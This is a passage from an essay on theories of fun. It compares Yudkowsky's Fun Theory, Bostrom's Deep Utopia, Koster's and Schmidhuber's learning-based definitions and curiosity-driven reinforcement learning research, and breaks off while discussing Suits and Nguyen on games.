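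Yudkowsky could say that a regular *Mario Kart* player is still learning. The commenter partly concedes this by describing such games as made for doing the same thing "better and better". A harder case is a man of seventy who stopped improving at bowling twenty years ago and still looks forward to his weekly game. Yudkowsky says he is describing how boredom should work in the long run, not how people's emotions work now. But his test for "should" is what people would want on reflection, and the bowler may still want to bowl after reflecting. He might tire of it if he lived for ten thousand years, but within an ordinary lifetime he shows that people can have fun without learning much, and that they don't all need the same amount of novelty.

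### The later series

By 2009, Yudkowsky was asking for more than novelty. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts and describes the series as a concrete theory of transhuman values. *31 Laws of Fun* presents the series' conditions most clearly.

Yudkowsky points out that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. He wants to clear away drudgery so that people can put their effort into better challenges. In his view, novelty has to keep pace with how quickly a person generalises, and people should grow more intelligent over time, but slowly enough to make sense of what they have lived through.

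Good difficulties should involve more than the intellect. Yudkowsky wants a world that fully engages people's senses and bodies, one more like the savanna where humans evolved than a windowless office. If people changed their bodies and brains, they would need surroundings that engaged the new ones just as well.

Many of Yudkowsky's laws concern who does the work and who decides. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas people in imaginary utopias tend to press buttons they don't understand. Yudkowsky asks what people could do with their own bodies and brains, or with tools they know how to build. He would prefer a world with stable rules that are the same for everybody, in which people plan their own futures rather than have someone else direct their lives.

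Yudkowsky argues that more options can make people worse off, because being able to skip a challenge makes it feel less real even to someone who refuses to skip it. If the option is a perfect virtual world or an addictive drug, people have to resist it every day, and a single lapse may ruin them. He also thinks that telling people truths they could have discovered for themselves isn't always kind.

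Other people are a source of challenge, since human brains are among the most complicated things we deal with. We also understand people through sympathy, not only by working out how to influence them. Yudkowsky therefore advises against giving people artificially perfect lovers, which would make life simpler in the wrong way. He also worries about scale, because our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a person might be the best at something and have a real say in decisions. Someone who compares herself with billions of strangers has little chance of either, and would have none against vastly superior machines. So he wants such machines kept out of human competitions unless people no longer mind being overshadowed.

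Under the rest of the laws, a life should get better as it goes on, partly through pleasant surprises, and what happens in it should have lasting consequences. It should also contain things to care about besides oneself. A much better world would have few people in desperate need of rescue, but its inhabitants could still care about their friends, the truth or a shared project.

By this point Yudkowsky had also become more cautious about modifying minds. In 2002 he was happy to detach an emotional drive from food and connect it to something else. In *31 Laws of Fun* he advises people to try changing their surroundings first, and then to prefer small mental changes to large ones. This makes it harder to satisfy all the laws at once, since he can't resolve every conflict between them by changing what people feel. He leaves that problem as an exercise for the reader.

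### One person's taste

Alicorn (2012), a LessWrong contributor, went through Yudkowsky's laws of fun in *Local Ordinances of Fun* and found that many would make her miserable. Her only comment on the law about pleasant surprises is a long scream. She looks up spoilers, and once left the room during a television programme to check on Wikipedia what was going to happen. When another contributor asked whether she would at least like an outing that turned out better than she expected, she said she wouldn't mind, but that it would be no better than knowing beforehand how much she would enjoy it.

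She has the same objection to self-reliance. If she wants to play the flute today, she doesn't want to wait because she is scheduled to whittle one in the seventeenth century. She also doesn't want to eat insects in an imitation savanna for fifty years while she works out how to fire a cooking pot. She points out that Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherers listened to other people's music and carried things in baskets that other people wove. She also asks why a life has to keep improving. She argues that a life that became tedious would no longer be as good as before, so one that really stayed as good would leave nothing to complain about.

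Several people thought Alicorn had read Yudkowsky's laws too strictly. Robert Miles pointed out that Yudkowsky asks only for something more like a savanna than a windowless office. Alicorn replied that offices have air conditioning, and she says in her post that the comparison is unfair because nobody designs a windowless office for people they like. Will Sawin suggested that each person's world could have rules that suit that person but that they didn't choose, so someone who cared only about the flute would start with a flute. This would meet many of Alicorn's complaints, but only if whoever fitted the rules knew her tastes very well.

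Alicorn's deeper objection is to enforcement. Yudkowsky worries that an available shortcut spoils a challenge, but she thinks forbidding the shortcut spoils it too. If a powerful machine withheld something from people because some law said life would be more fun without it, they would know that somebody had decided this for them. She compares it to the busywork she resented at school. A problem the machine could solve at once, but won't, doesn't feel to her like a real problem.

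Vladimir Nesov replied that nobody should give the laws to a machine to enforce. In his view, the series trains readers to notice what is wrong with attractive descriptions of utopia, and a machine would need a way to work out what people want, not a list. This is a fair account of what Yudkowsky was doing, and it removes much of the threat. It also means that the laws fall well short of specifying fun, since readers have to rely on their own sense of what they would enjoy to use them.

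Alicorn's objection succeeds against the laws as universal rules, but it is stronger against some than others. She doesn't attack the basic claims about challenge and novelty, though she warns readers not to take her silence for agreement. Most of her complaints are about what form fun should take and who chooses it. A designer could meet many of them by letting her opt out of activities such as whittling.

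### Bostrom's five rings

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, begins by supposing that people develop superintelligent machines safely and use them well, making human labour and all other practical effort obsolete. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept, and a machine could edit new knowledge into your brain, so you would have no practical reason to go running or to study. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental" because nobody needs to do anything for the sake of something else.

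The obvious objection to this world is that it would be empty. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares present-day people to insects, whose soft parts are held in shape by a hard outer shell. Our shell includes necessities such as paying the rent and brushing our teeth. If people no longer had to do anything, they might become "contented pleasure blobs". Bostrom responds with what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence": pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose and "sociocultural entanglement". Each is meant to make life richer for someone who finds the previous ones insufficient.

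Bostrom begins with pleasure because it is available in any case. A civilisation that understood the brain could make everyone feel wonderful all the time, and he thinks that people who sneer at this might change their minds if they tried it. They sneer partly because they imagine a drug user on a dirty mattress. But the pleasure could also have texture. People could take it in contemplating beauty or understanding deep truths, with minds improved so that they could appreciate more of both.

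They would still be passive, so Bostrom adds activity, which is worth doing for its own sake even when it isn't useful. He gives it direction through artificial purpose, and in the interview he uses golf to explain both. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, and anyone who did could carry it there by hand. But a golfer sets herself the goal of getting it there with a club, and since using the club is part of the goal, no machine can achieve it for her. People could set themselves any number of goals with such limits built in. This is close to Bogost's view of play, except that Bostrom's players have to make up the limits instead of finding them.

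Yudkowsky's law about unwanted options casts doubt on this. If being able to bypass a challenge makes it feel less real, golf would feel very unreal in a world where machines could grant any wish. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* had raised a similar problem for learning, arguing that once people could copy insights from one brain to another, learning the slow way would be a pretence, with no "true victory" in it.

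The experience of people who solve puzzles suggests that Yudkowsky's law is too general. Another reader in the same thread called working out the Rubik's Cube the highlight of seventh grade, and was pleased to have done it without a "cheater book". The book's availability didn't spoil the achievement, and may even have added to it. Scott Alexander similarly notes in *Book Review*, his review of Bostrom, that Everest climbers could already hire a helicopter, but everyone knows that doesn't count. The law may still hold where the shortcut is a constant temptation or where people wanted the result more than the challenge.

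Alexander has a different doubt about sport. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly what a given body can do. If scientists could perfectly predict from a lifter's genes and training how much she would lift next year, lifters could compete only over who missed the fewest training sessions. If athletes could buy new bodies, the richest might win. These problems are worse for contests of physical talent than for games in general, since two players could still surprise each other at chess. But they show that artificial purpose depends on uncertainty, which may be limited in a solved world.

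Alexander prefers setting aside places where the machines don't help, an idea he says Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die, so the danger would be real. But someone would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changed her mind on the way down.

Some people will feel that even a dangerous climb is a made-up purpose. For them, Bostrom adds purposes that come from ties to other people. Suppose Ann cares about Ben getting what he wants, and Ben wants her to do a certain thing herself. Ann then has a real reason to do it, and she can't hand the task to a machine. Alexander finds this gimmicky when people set it up deliberately, as when one promises to be sad unless the other climbs Everest. Bostrom agrees that the bare case is a bit "hokey", but he thinks milder versions are common. A tradition may survive only if people perform its rituals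 themselves instead of leaving them to robots. Greenberg gives the example of a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if a machine had written it, however good it was.

Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty in 2002. He asked how anyone could do something important for a loved one who was never in danger. His answer was a multiplayer game, in which you might help her conquer a kingdom she couldn't conquer alone. For this to be serious altruism, she has to want the kingdom enough to be unhappy without it, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a good world should contain even that much unhappiness. The alternative was to adjust people's emotions so that giving someone a great benefit felt as satisfying as saving them from disaster. The friends in Bostrom's example have the same choice, because Ben doesn't give Ann much of a purpose if he hardly cares whether she does what he asks.

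Bostrom also expects people to notice reasons that urgent needs now obscure. He compares these "quiet values" to stars, which are in the sky all day but visible only after sunset. They include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. A 2024 review titled *Deep Utopia*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, suggests a more direct defence. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and if they are right, much of the problem disappears. The reviewer complains that Bostrom treats this as a minor detail, and expects someone who lived for millions of years to come to feel very differently about having a purpose.

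In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson repeats his earlier objection to Yudkowsky, arguing that Bostrom has described what would satisfy people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies. People in other periods wanted honour, victory over their enemies, or countless descendants, and Hanson thinks the far future will be stranger still. The objection is weaker against Bostrom than it was against Yudkowsky, because artificial purpose can include almost any goal, such as winning honour in a tournament. But a man who wants to conquer his neighbours needs neighbours who don't want him to, and Bostrom's rings can't give him that without making their lives worse.

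### The place of pleasure

Both writers expect a good future to contain a great deal of pleasure. Yudkowsky notes that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than an expert lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes, and he would like to correct the imbalance. The rewards he attaches to problems in the 2002 account are also pleasures, but he wants people to feel them because they are making progress. He thinks Peer's contentment does nothing to make the table legs worthwhile, and says Peer might as well have become a limbless, eyeless blob having fantastic orgasms.

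Bostrom values raw pleasure much more than Yudkowsky does. He tells Greenberg that it is "intellectually uninteresting" but "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He thinks people should add to it, which is why his list includes other things, but someone with only pleasure would already have much of what he is offering. Some of Yudkowsky's readers felt the same way. One complained that Yudkowsky kept mentioning orgasmium, a name for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible and nothing else, as if it ought to be horrifying. The reader was more horrified by the idea of spending eternity proving useless theorems, like Sisyphus with his rock.

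The difference affects how each treats repetition. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom says that your 162,330th cup of tea may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total of table legs, probably on purpose. A cup of tea is pleasant again each time because thirst and appetite return. Yudkowsky knew this about food, joking that humans have been known to eat more than one Pringle, but he counted it against food as a source of lasting fun.

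Bostrom doubts that stagnation would have to be tedious. He imagines it as a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules. That sounds like Yudkowsky's middle-level novelty, but a kaleidoscope soon stops teaching you anything. Alexander also reports Bostrom's suggestion that people who had run out of new art might adjust what interests them and enjoy ever finer distinctions. By Yudkowsky's standard, this is Peer's mistake again. If people find the thousandth version of a painting fascinating only because they have altered themselves to care about a slightly different blue, they are like someone replaying a video game with new pixels. Bostrom can reply that art lovers already train themselves to notice small differences, and people generally admire them for it. That reply works as long as the painting contains something for them to discover; otherwise, the only defense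 of the practice is the pleasure it gives.

Neither writer says how much of one good should make up for the loss of another. Hammerton makes this complaint about Bostrom, who suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might compensate for a lack of meaning but gives no way to weigh them. Suppose a planner has to choose between two futures. In the first, everyone feels perfect bliss and nobody ever does anything. In the second, people feel rather less pleasure, but they have friends, difficult problems and something to look forward to. Yudkowsky's remarks about blobs leave little doubt that he would choose the second. The second also does better on Bostrom's list, but if pleasure is the most important single thing, a large enough difference in pleasure could make the first future better, and he doesn't say how large.

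## Can fun be defined as learning?

If fun is learning, we can at least start to measure it, which neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom shows how to do. The definition would also be a structural specification. It would describe fun by what an agent does and how the agent relates to its task, without mentioning feelings, so a mind that had never enjoyed anything could still apply it.

### Mastering a problem

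In *A Theory of Fun for Game Design*, the game designer Raph Koster defines fun as "the act of mastering a problem mentally". A reviewer on the blog Only a Game complained that Koster had reached this definition by excluding every ordinary use of the word that didn't fit. The reviewer thought Koster should have coined a new term, and called his version "kfun" to distinguish it from the usual kind.

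Koster replied in *Sorts of fun, sorts of kfun?* by listing what he doesn't count as fun. He excludes contests over social status, visceral reactions such as the feeling of falling, and aesthetic delight, which he thinks comes from recognising a pattern rather than learning one. Any of these can come with fun, but he thinks they can also occur without it. Vertigo, for example, is a response of the inner ear much like seasickness, which nobody calls fun. Koster thinks people have fun when they learn to interpret their bodies' signals and act on them, as they do when they ride a bike or climb a mountain.

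The seasickness example shows that a sensation isn't enough for fun, but it doesn't show that learning makes the difference. A passenger strapped into a roller coaster has nothing to steer and, after a few rides, very little to learn, yet most English speakers would say she is clearly having fun. The reviewer is therefore right about how people use the word. Koster can still study the kind of fun that comes from learning, as long as he doesn't generalize his findings to everything people call fun.

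Koster also describes fun as the positive feedback that the brain gives for learning. This differs from his first definition, in which fun is the act of mastering a problem. If fun is the feedback, a mind could master problem after problem without having any fun. We would also have to say what makes the feedback positive. The obvious answer is that it feels good, so only Koster's first definition is structural.

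### Fun in bits

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on a mathematical version of the idea, stated in terms of compression. Compressing a record means writing a shorter version that someone could use to rebuild the original exactly. For example, "AB fifty times" compresses a hundred letters. Shortening a record this way requires finding a pattern in it, so the better an agent can compress its experience, the more of that experience it understands. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that saves an observer from describing the fall of each apple separately.

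Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes to reward an agent whenever it learns to compress its past better than before. Two years later Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, called this reward "fun". In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here t is one moment in the agent's life and t+1 is the next. The history h(≤t+1) is the complete record of what the agent has sensed, done and received as reward up to t+1. The compressor p(t) is the agent's model of the world before it learned from the latest event, and p(t+1) is the improved model. C(p, h) is the length of h in bits when the agent compresses it with p, including the description of p itself and the corrections for whatever p gets wrong. The reward r(t+1) is the number of bits the agent saves by replacing p(t)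 with p(t+1).

Suppose an agent watches a row of coloured lamps, and its record of them takes 900 bits. It notices that green always follows red. The same record now takes 700 bits, so the agent's reward is 900 − 700 = 200. Later it notices a rarer pattern that shortens the record to 690 bits, for a reward of 10. If the lamps had flashed at random, no new compressor would have shortened the record, and the reward would have been 0. The reward would also be 0 if the agent already knew every pattern in the lamps, because it could not shorten the record any further.

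Both lengths have to describe the same history. The record grows over time, so an agent that compared yesterday's record with today's longer one might seem to be getting worse when it had only seen more. The compressor's own length also has to count, because otherwise the agent could memorise the whole record in the compressor and earn a large reward without finding any pattern.

Schmidhuber recalls learning to juggle three balls after the age of 25, managing one second at first, then two, then four. In a mirror, he saw himself grin idiotically whenever he made progress, and he later saw the same grin on his small daughter when she first stood up by herself. He was still a bad juggler when he grinned, but he was having fun because he was improving. This fits the subtraction in the formula well, since it rewards improvement rather than skill.

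He explains jokes the same way. One of his examples is the claim that the "Four Big F's" drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects another F needs extra bits to store the surprise. A moment later she sees how the last word fits with what she already knew, and she no longer needs some of those bits.

The same material can be fun for one mind and seem like noise to another. The digits of π look random to a learner who only counts how often each digit occurs, though a short program can produce them all. Schmidhuber thinks Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and says people who have studied its principles tend to like it more.

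The agent watching the lamps has earned 200 + 10 = 210 bits, which equals 900 − 690, because the total for a given record depends only on where the agent started and where it ended. If the shortest possible description of the lamps takes 650 bits, the agent can earn at most 40 more from that record, however long it studies. This illustrates Yudkowsky's remark that learning uses up fun. For the same reason, the agent can't gain by forgetting what it has learned, since it would lose 200 bits by forgetting the first pattern and only win them back by relearning it. Schmidhuber points out, however, that practical systems often test their models only on recent experience and so may overlook a decline on older material. Such an agent could in principle earn the same reward repeatedly.

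The third consequence is that an agent saves about as many bits by reading the solution to a puzzle as by working it out. Most people who like puzzles would say that reading the answer spoils the fun. Koster's word "mastering" suggests that the player has to do the work, but the formula has no such requirement.

### Static, dark rooms and boredom

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned rewards for their prediction errors, on the theory that an agent has most to learn where its predictions fail. But television static is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for errors can watch it indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

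*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains the problem in general terms. Even if the agent had a perfect model of the world, its expected reward would equal the randomness of what happened next, so it would seek out the most random events. One proposed remedy is to make the agent ignore whatever it can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers defeated this remedy by giving the agent a remote control for the TV. Because the agent could then change the picture, the static counted as something it could affect.

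Rewarding surprise works much better in games. The 2018 experiments also produced agents that could play many Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. The researchers suggest this is because designers arrange games to lead players from one learnable thing to the next. If so, this is some evidence for Koster's view, at least about what designers do, but it doesn't show that players enjoy the games for that reason.

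In 1991 Schmidhuber switched to rewarding improvement, which should fall to zero when the agent watches static. But improvement is hard to measure in practice. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, point out that a random event can make a comparison of the agent's error before and after learning from that event very inaccurate. They train a second model to estimate how much error would remain after the agent had learned all it could. The reward is the current error minus that estimate. If the agent's error is 10 and learning could not remove 4 of it, the reward is 6. For pure static, learning could not remove any of the error, so the reward is 0. In a small simulated world that mixed learnable events with random ones, agents with this reward learned faster and ended with more accurate models than agents that sought errors or unfamiliar places.

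Bhaskara and Wang's reward measures how much the agent still has to learn, which isn't quite how much it is learning. The two should add up to roughly the same total over a whole run, which makes the reward a good guide for exploration. But it would be an odd definition of fun, since the agent would have the most fun when it first met a problem, before it had understood anything. Koster remarks in *Fun in class, in sex?* that "the promise of fun is not fun", and the reward measures something closer to that promise than to fun itself.

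*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) stays closer to Schmidhuber's idea. It uses two models. The second estimates how wrong the first would have been before its latest update, and the agent's reward is the drop from that estimate to the first model's current error. In a noisy three-dimensional maze, this agent explored more places than rival agents. Hou, An and Du took the idea from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people track their learning progress as they explore. That study is the best evidence here that the formula describes something in humans, though it concerns what people choose to explore, not what they would call fun.

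An agent that tries to avoid surprise has the opposite problem. It could sit in a dark room forever, since nothing there would surprise it. Critics raise this objection against the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things act to keep surprise low. A book review headed *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks the limited appeal of the dark room shows there is more to life than reducing surprise.

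Friston's defenders reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, most agents would be highly surprised to find themselves locked in a dark room, and so would try to avoid it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not mind. This answer is reasonable for people and bats, but it works because evolution or a designer has already given the creature preferences about where to be, in the form of expectations. It doesn't tell us what fun is, because somebody would have to put in the preference for fun first.

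Schmidhuber's agent leaves the dark room without any such preference. Once it can predict the darkness perfectly, it has nothing more to learn there, so its reward falls to zero and it looks for something else, without needing a separate mechanism for boredom.

In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) argue that a simple curious agent never stops treating new things as new, and so becomes obsessed with a few outcomes. They compare their solution to a game between a thrower and a catcher. The catcher learns to predict where the ball will go without knowing which throw the thrower has chosen. As the catcher improves, familiar throws lose value, which Yu, Chang and Kanai call boredom. They reward the thrower for the catcher's improvement, so it has to keep inventing throws that the catcher can learn. They argue that if the thrower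 were rewarded for the catcher's mistakes instead, it would settle into repeating a single throw.

In tests, agents with boredom consistently built better models of their surroundings than other curious agents did. Those surroundings contained no randomness, so the tests don't show whether boredom would also get an agent away from a television showing random noise. But they suggest that boredom can work without feeling unpleasant. Yudkowsky said much the same about human boredom.

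### Learning that is no fun

If fun is learning, students should enjoy revising for exams. Koster replies that much of what happens in class isn't learning in his sense. Students who memorise disconnected facts are mapping "a chunk of static", because nobody has shown them the pattern underneath. Other students have already found the pattern, as Koster had when his literature classes stopped being fun. He had mastered the methods of analysis, and each essay proved it again.

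Schmidhuber's formula supports Koster here. A student who memorises forty dates as unrelated facts can recite them all, but she hasn't compressed them, because her new "compressor" is just a copy of the list. If she discovers that the dates follow from a few causes, she can compress them a good deal. The formula therefore predicts that she will find history more fun when she understands it, which seems right.

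Defining fun as learning works less well for a student who finally understands chemical equations at two in the morning, seven hours before an exam she expects to fail. She has found a real pattern that was neither too easy nor too hard for her, but she may still be miserable. Koster can blame a dull class on a poor match between the student and the material, but this student's problem is her dread of the exam.

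Betrayal is an even stronger counterexample to defining fun as learning. Suppose a woman finds letters that show her husband has been having an affair for two years. His late meetings, his second phone and the holiday he cancelled each used to need a separate explanation, and now a single fact explains them all. Because she has compressed two years of her life in a minute, the formula implies that this painful discovery is the most fun she has had in months.

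Schmidhuber could reply that the woman's discovery was a small amount of fun and a large amount of pain. He also gives agents external rewards, which can be negative, as when a robot bumps into a wall, and he suggests adding these to the reward for learning. People in her position do sometimes say they were relieved that things finally made sense. But relief at understanding is not fun, not even a small amount outweighed by grief. If we say instead that learning is fun only when it doesn't hurt, we have brought feelings back into the definition.

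It may be possible to exclude the betrayal without mentioning feelings. A reader who came across the same letters in a detective novel would make the same inferences as the wife and have great fun. When one of his readers asked how novels could be fun on his theory, Koster answered that following a plot and a complicated character is itself a way of learning a system. But the reader of the detective novel, unlike the wife, has nothing at stake. Crawford and Brock's "set-outsideness" and Oh and Pham's "liberation" are similar ideas. Perhaps fun is learning done while our ordinary concerns are suspended. That definition would be more accurate than "fun is learning", though it would still leave out fun that involves hardly any learning.

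### Fun that teaches little

Schmidhuber advises listeners not to choose a song they have just heard ten times in a row, because it has become too predictable, or one whose rhythm and harmony are completely unfamiliar. This is good advice for choosing the next song, but people also sing along at weddings to songs they have known for thirty years. They know every note, and most would say they were having fun.

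Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, says that "known beauty is boring" unless it brings external reward. He calls a thing beautiful when the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting only while the description is still getting shorter, so an old song can be beautiful without being interesting. If someone loves the song because it was playing during a first kiss, Schmidhuber counts that pleasure as external. Koster would probably call the wedding guests' pleasure delight, because they recognise a pattern they already know.

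These explanations are plausible for somebody listening quietly at home, but less convincing for a crowd of guests shouting the chorus. Also, if we call every enjoyable thing that teaches nothing "delight" or "external reward", no example could count against the claim that fun is learning, and the claim would only describe how Koster and Schmidhuber have decided to use the word "fun".

Favourite games are a less clear case, because players often keep improving for longer than they realise. Another of Koster's readers describes his mother playing *Tetris*, a game in which blocks fall faster and faster, until her brain seems to change gear and she clears line after line. She learned the rules long ago, but she may still be getting quicker. One version of Schmidhuber's formula can count this, because it treats halving the time a compressor takes as worth one saved bit. The formula can't account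 for the elderly bowler who no longer improves, since it implies that his weekly game should be worth almost nothing to him.

The formula also gets the amount of fun wrong. According to Schmidhuber, a good joke saves a few bits. Suppose an accountant notices that one column in an enormous spreadsheet is double another. She no longer needs to store the doubled column, so she saves millions of bits. She may be briefly pleased, but she hasn't had a million times as much fun as someone who laughed at the joke. Schmidhuber allows other ways to compare the old length with the new one, and a different comparison might shrink the gap. But to choose the right one, we would already have to know how much fun each thing was, so an agent that didn't know this couldn't use the formula to rank futures.

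### What the name adds

The betrayed wife and the bowler show that learning progress is neither enough for fun nor necessary for it, but it still explains a good deal about narrow fun. It explains why a puzzle is dull when it is far too hard and again once you have solved it, and why a child can love a game that bores her parents. Schmidhuber also says that the comfort of a hot bath on a cold day isn't the kind of reward he means, which matches ordinary English, where the bath is pleasant but not fun. I would be surprised if any good account of puzzles, new games or jokes left learning out.

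The word "fun" gives someone who accepts all this no reason to think that learning progress is still the valuable part of fun, or that a future agent should aim at it directly. Schmidhuber uses "curiosity reward", "creativity reward", "aesthetic reward" and "fun" as names for the same quantity, and an agent would behave the same way whichever name its designer chose. He also writes of "internal joy", though the formula doesn't require the agent to feel any. We think well of fun because of games, parties and jokes we have enjoyed, and whether we should think equally well of saved bits is a separate question.

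Schmidhuber argues for building curiosity into machines because it is useful. External rewards are rare, and an agent that has explored its world out of curiosity can often reach an external goal sooner. He admits that curiosity can also "kill the cat", but assumes that the real world is benign enough for the benefits to outweigh the risks. This is an argument for learning as an instrumental value. An agent built on his plan would seek learning for its own sake, but an engineer's practical reason for giving it that desire doesn't show that learning is worth wanting for its own sake.

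One of Schmidhuber's illustrations shows what might follow from taking the formula as a terminal value. An agent lives among red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent's best policy is to keep opening new red boxes. With enough boxes, it could go on scoring well for a billion years without making a friend, finishing a project or using anything it had learned. Defining this as fun doesn't answer the objection that it sounds like a poor future.

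## Is fun the pursuit of conscious goals?

The agent that opened red boxes for a billion years never stopped learning, but its learning served no project. Perhaps fun requires a goal. In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, one reader suggested that the things exempt from boredom are "activities that work towards your goal", and that these can even be quite fun. Another pictured boredom as different parts of the brain complaining that the current activity hasn't helped with their own goals lately. We can extend this idea into a definition of fun as the pursuit of conscious goals, though neither reader went that far.

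### Two readings and four cases

The word "conscious" can describe either the goal or whoever has it. On a strict reading, an agent has fun when it pursues a goal it is aware of having. On a loose reading, a conscious being has fun when it pursues any goal, whether or not it is aware of that goal. A man who wanders towards the smell of baking without noticing that he is hungry satisfies only the loose reading.

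The strict reading appeals to people who want to keep feelings out of the definition. We can find out what somebody is trying to do by asking her, or by watching how she responds to obstacles, without knowing how any of it feels. The reading also doesn't depend on human tastes. A mind that cared nothing for music, food or company could still know what its goals were, so the reading suits anyone who hopes that alien minds will achieve their own aims.

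The loose reading keeps most of those advantages and also covers creatures that can't report their goals. A puppy chasing a ball seems to be having fun, though it may not know it has a goal. The reading still requires a conscious being, so it excludes a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees without experiencing anything.

Only a conscious being can be aware of a goal, so any activity that fits the strict reading also fits the loose one. An activity that fits the strict reading but isn't fun is therefore a counterexample to both readings, and so is any fun that involves no goal.

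Consciously pursuing a goal is not enough for fun. Suppose a woman is filling in her tax form on the night it is due. She knows exactly what she is trying to do, badly wants to do it, and is making steady progress, but she isn't having fun.

Suppose a man is listening to his manager read out sales figures when a colleague mutters a pun, and he laughs before he can stop himself. He has had a few seconds of fun without trying to. The pleasant surprises that Yudkowsky recommends raise the same difficulty. The man did have a goal, to follow the figures, but the pun interrupted it. If having any goal satisfies the loose reading, then nearly everyone who is awake satisfies it nearly all the time.

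A child rolling down a grassy hill is harder to classify. She might have the goal of rolling, and a six-year-old could tell you so. She isn't trying to get to the bottom, since she would be cross if her father carried her there, and she runs back up when she arrives. But a toddler who tips over by accident and shrieks with delight as she rolls didn't have the goal of rolling when the fun started. She acquires it a few seconds later, when she wants to do it again.

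The last case is a climber on a hard route. She knows where she is going and wants to get there, and she is having fun even though her forearms ache and she is a little frightened.

| Case | Is it fun? | Is the person pursuing a goal they are aware of? | Is the person pursuing any goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected joke | Yes | Not one that the joke serves | Not one that the joke serves |
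| Rolling down a hill | Yes | The older child is; the toddler isn't at first | Yes, if rolling can itself be the goal |
| Hard climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The climb is the only case that both readings clearly get right, but neither explains it. The tax form also has a clear goal, some difficulty and a real chance of failure, so something else must distinguish the two.

### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, offers a good candidate. Ludwig Wittgenstein had claimed that games have no common thread, and Suits replied with a definition. To play a game, he wrote, is to make a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full version has four parts, and the word "lusory" in three of them comes from the Latin for "game":

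- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball passing through a hoop.
- The lusory means are the ways of reaching that goal that the rules allow, such as throwing the ball but not fetching a ladder.
- The constitutive rules forbid efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
- The lusory attitude is the player's reason for accepting those rules, which is that they make the activity possible.

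Suits also distinguishes the prelusory goal from two others, in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes. The first is winning, which we can describe only in terms of the game. The second is the player's goal in taking part, such as getting exercise, which isn't strictly part of the game.

The climber's prelusory goal is to reach the top of the cliff, which she could do by the footpath. She has chosen to use only her hands and feet on the rock because otherwise she wouldn't be climbing. A New Statesman (2019) article on Suits points out that a mountain climber would turn down a helicopter ride. The woman with the tax form, however, would press a button that completed it correctly. Asking whether someone would accept a shortcut therefore distinguishes the climb from the tax form without mentioning pleasure.

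But the test identifies play, and play isn't always fun. Four people can finish a dull game of Monopoly, keeping every rule for the sake of the game, and agree afterwards that it was a waste of an evening. Not all fun is a game in Suits's sense, either. The man who laughed at the pun overcame no obstacle, and the child didn't choose rolling as an inefficient way to get downhill.

Suits uses his definition of games to argue that playing them is the ideal of human existence, because it would be the only thing worth doing in utopia. He imagines a world with unlimited goods, companionship and sexual partners, where nobody is ill in body or mind. People there have nothing left to achieve, so they have no reason to do anything merely as a means. They need an activity that serves no further end and in which the effort is inseparable from what is valuable in itself. Games fit because their rules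 make the effort part of the goal. Suits's hero, Aesop's Grasshopper, accepts this argument so completely that he refuses to work even to avoid starving in winter.

Bostrom's artificial purposes are a more modest version of this idea, since he treats them as only one of several things that would make utopia worth living in. He is right to be more modest, because a violinist in utopia who could have a machine produce the music may still want to play the violin, and her playing isn't just a way to fill the room with sound. It is also doubtful that companionship could be in unlimited supply, because friends have wishes of their own, and getting along with them takes some effort that nobody invented for a game.

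Even if games were all that remained, they might not be the best thing in life. Courage in real danger, for example, could be worth more than chess even though it would disappear from Suits's utopia. But his argument does establish that people could still have goals after meeting all their needs, because they can adopt a goal for the sake of pursuing it.

### Wanting to win for an evening

In *Games and the Art of Agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2019) distinguishes two motives for playing games. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for what follows, such as prize money. A striving player adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Someone who plays poker for both the money and the joy of it has both motives.

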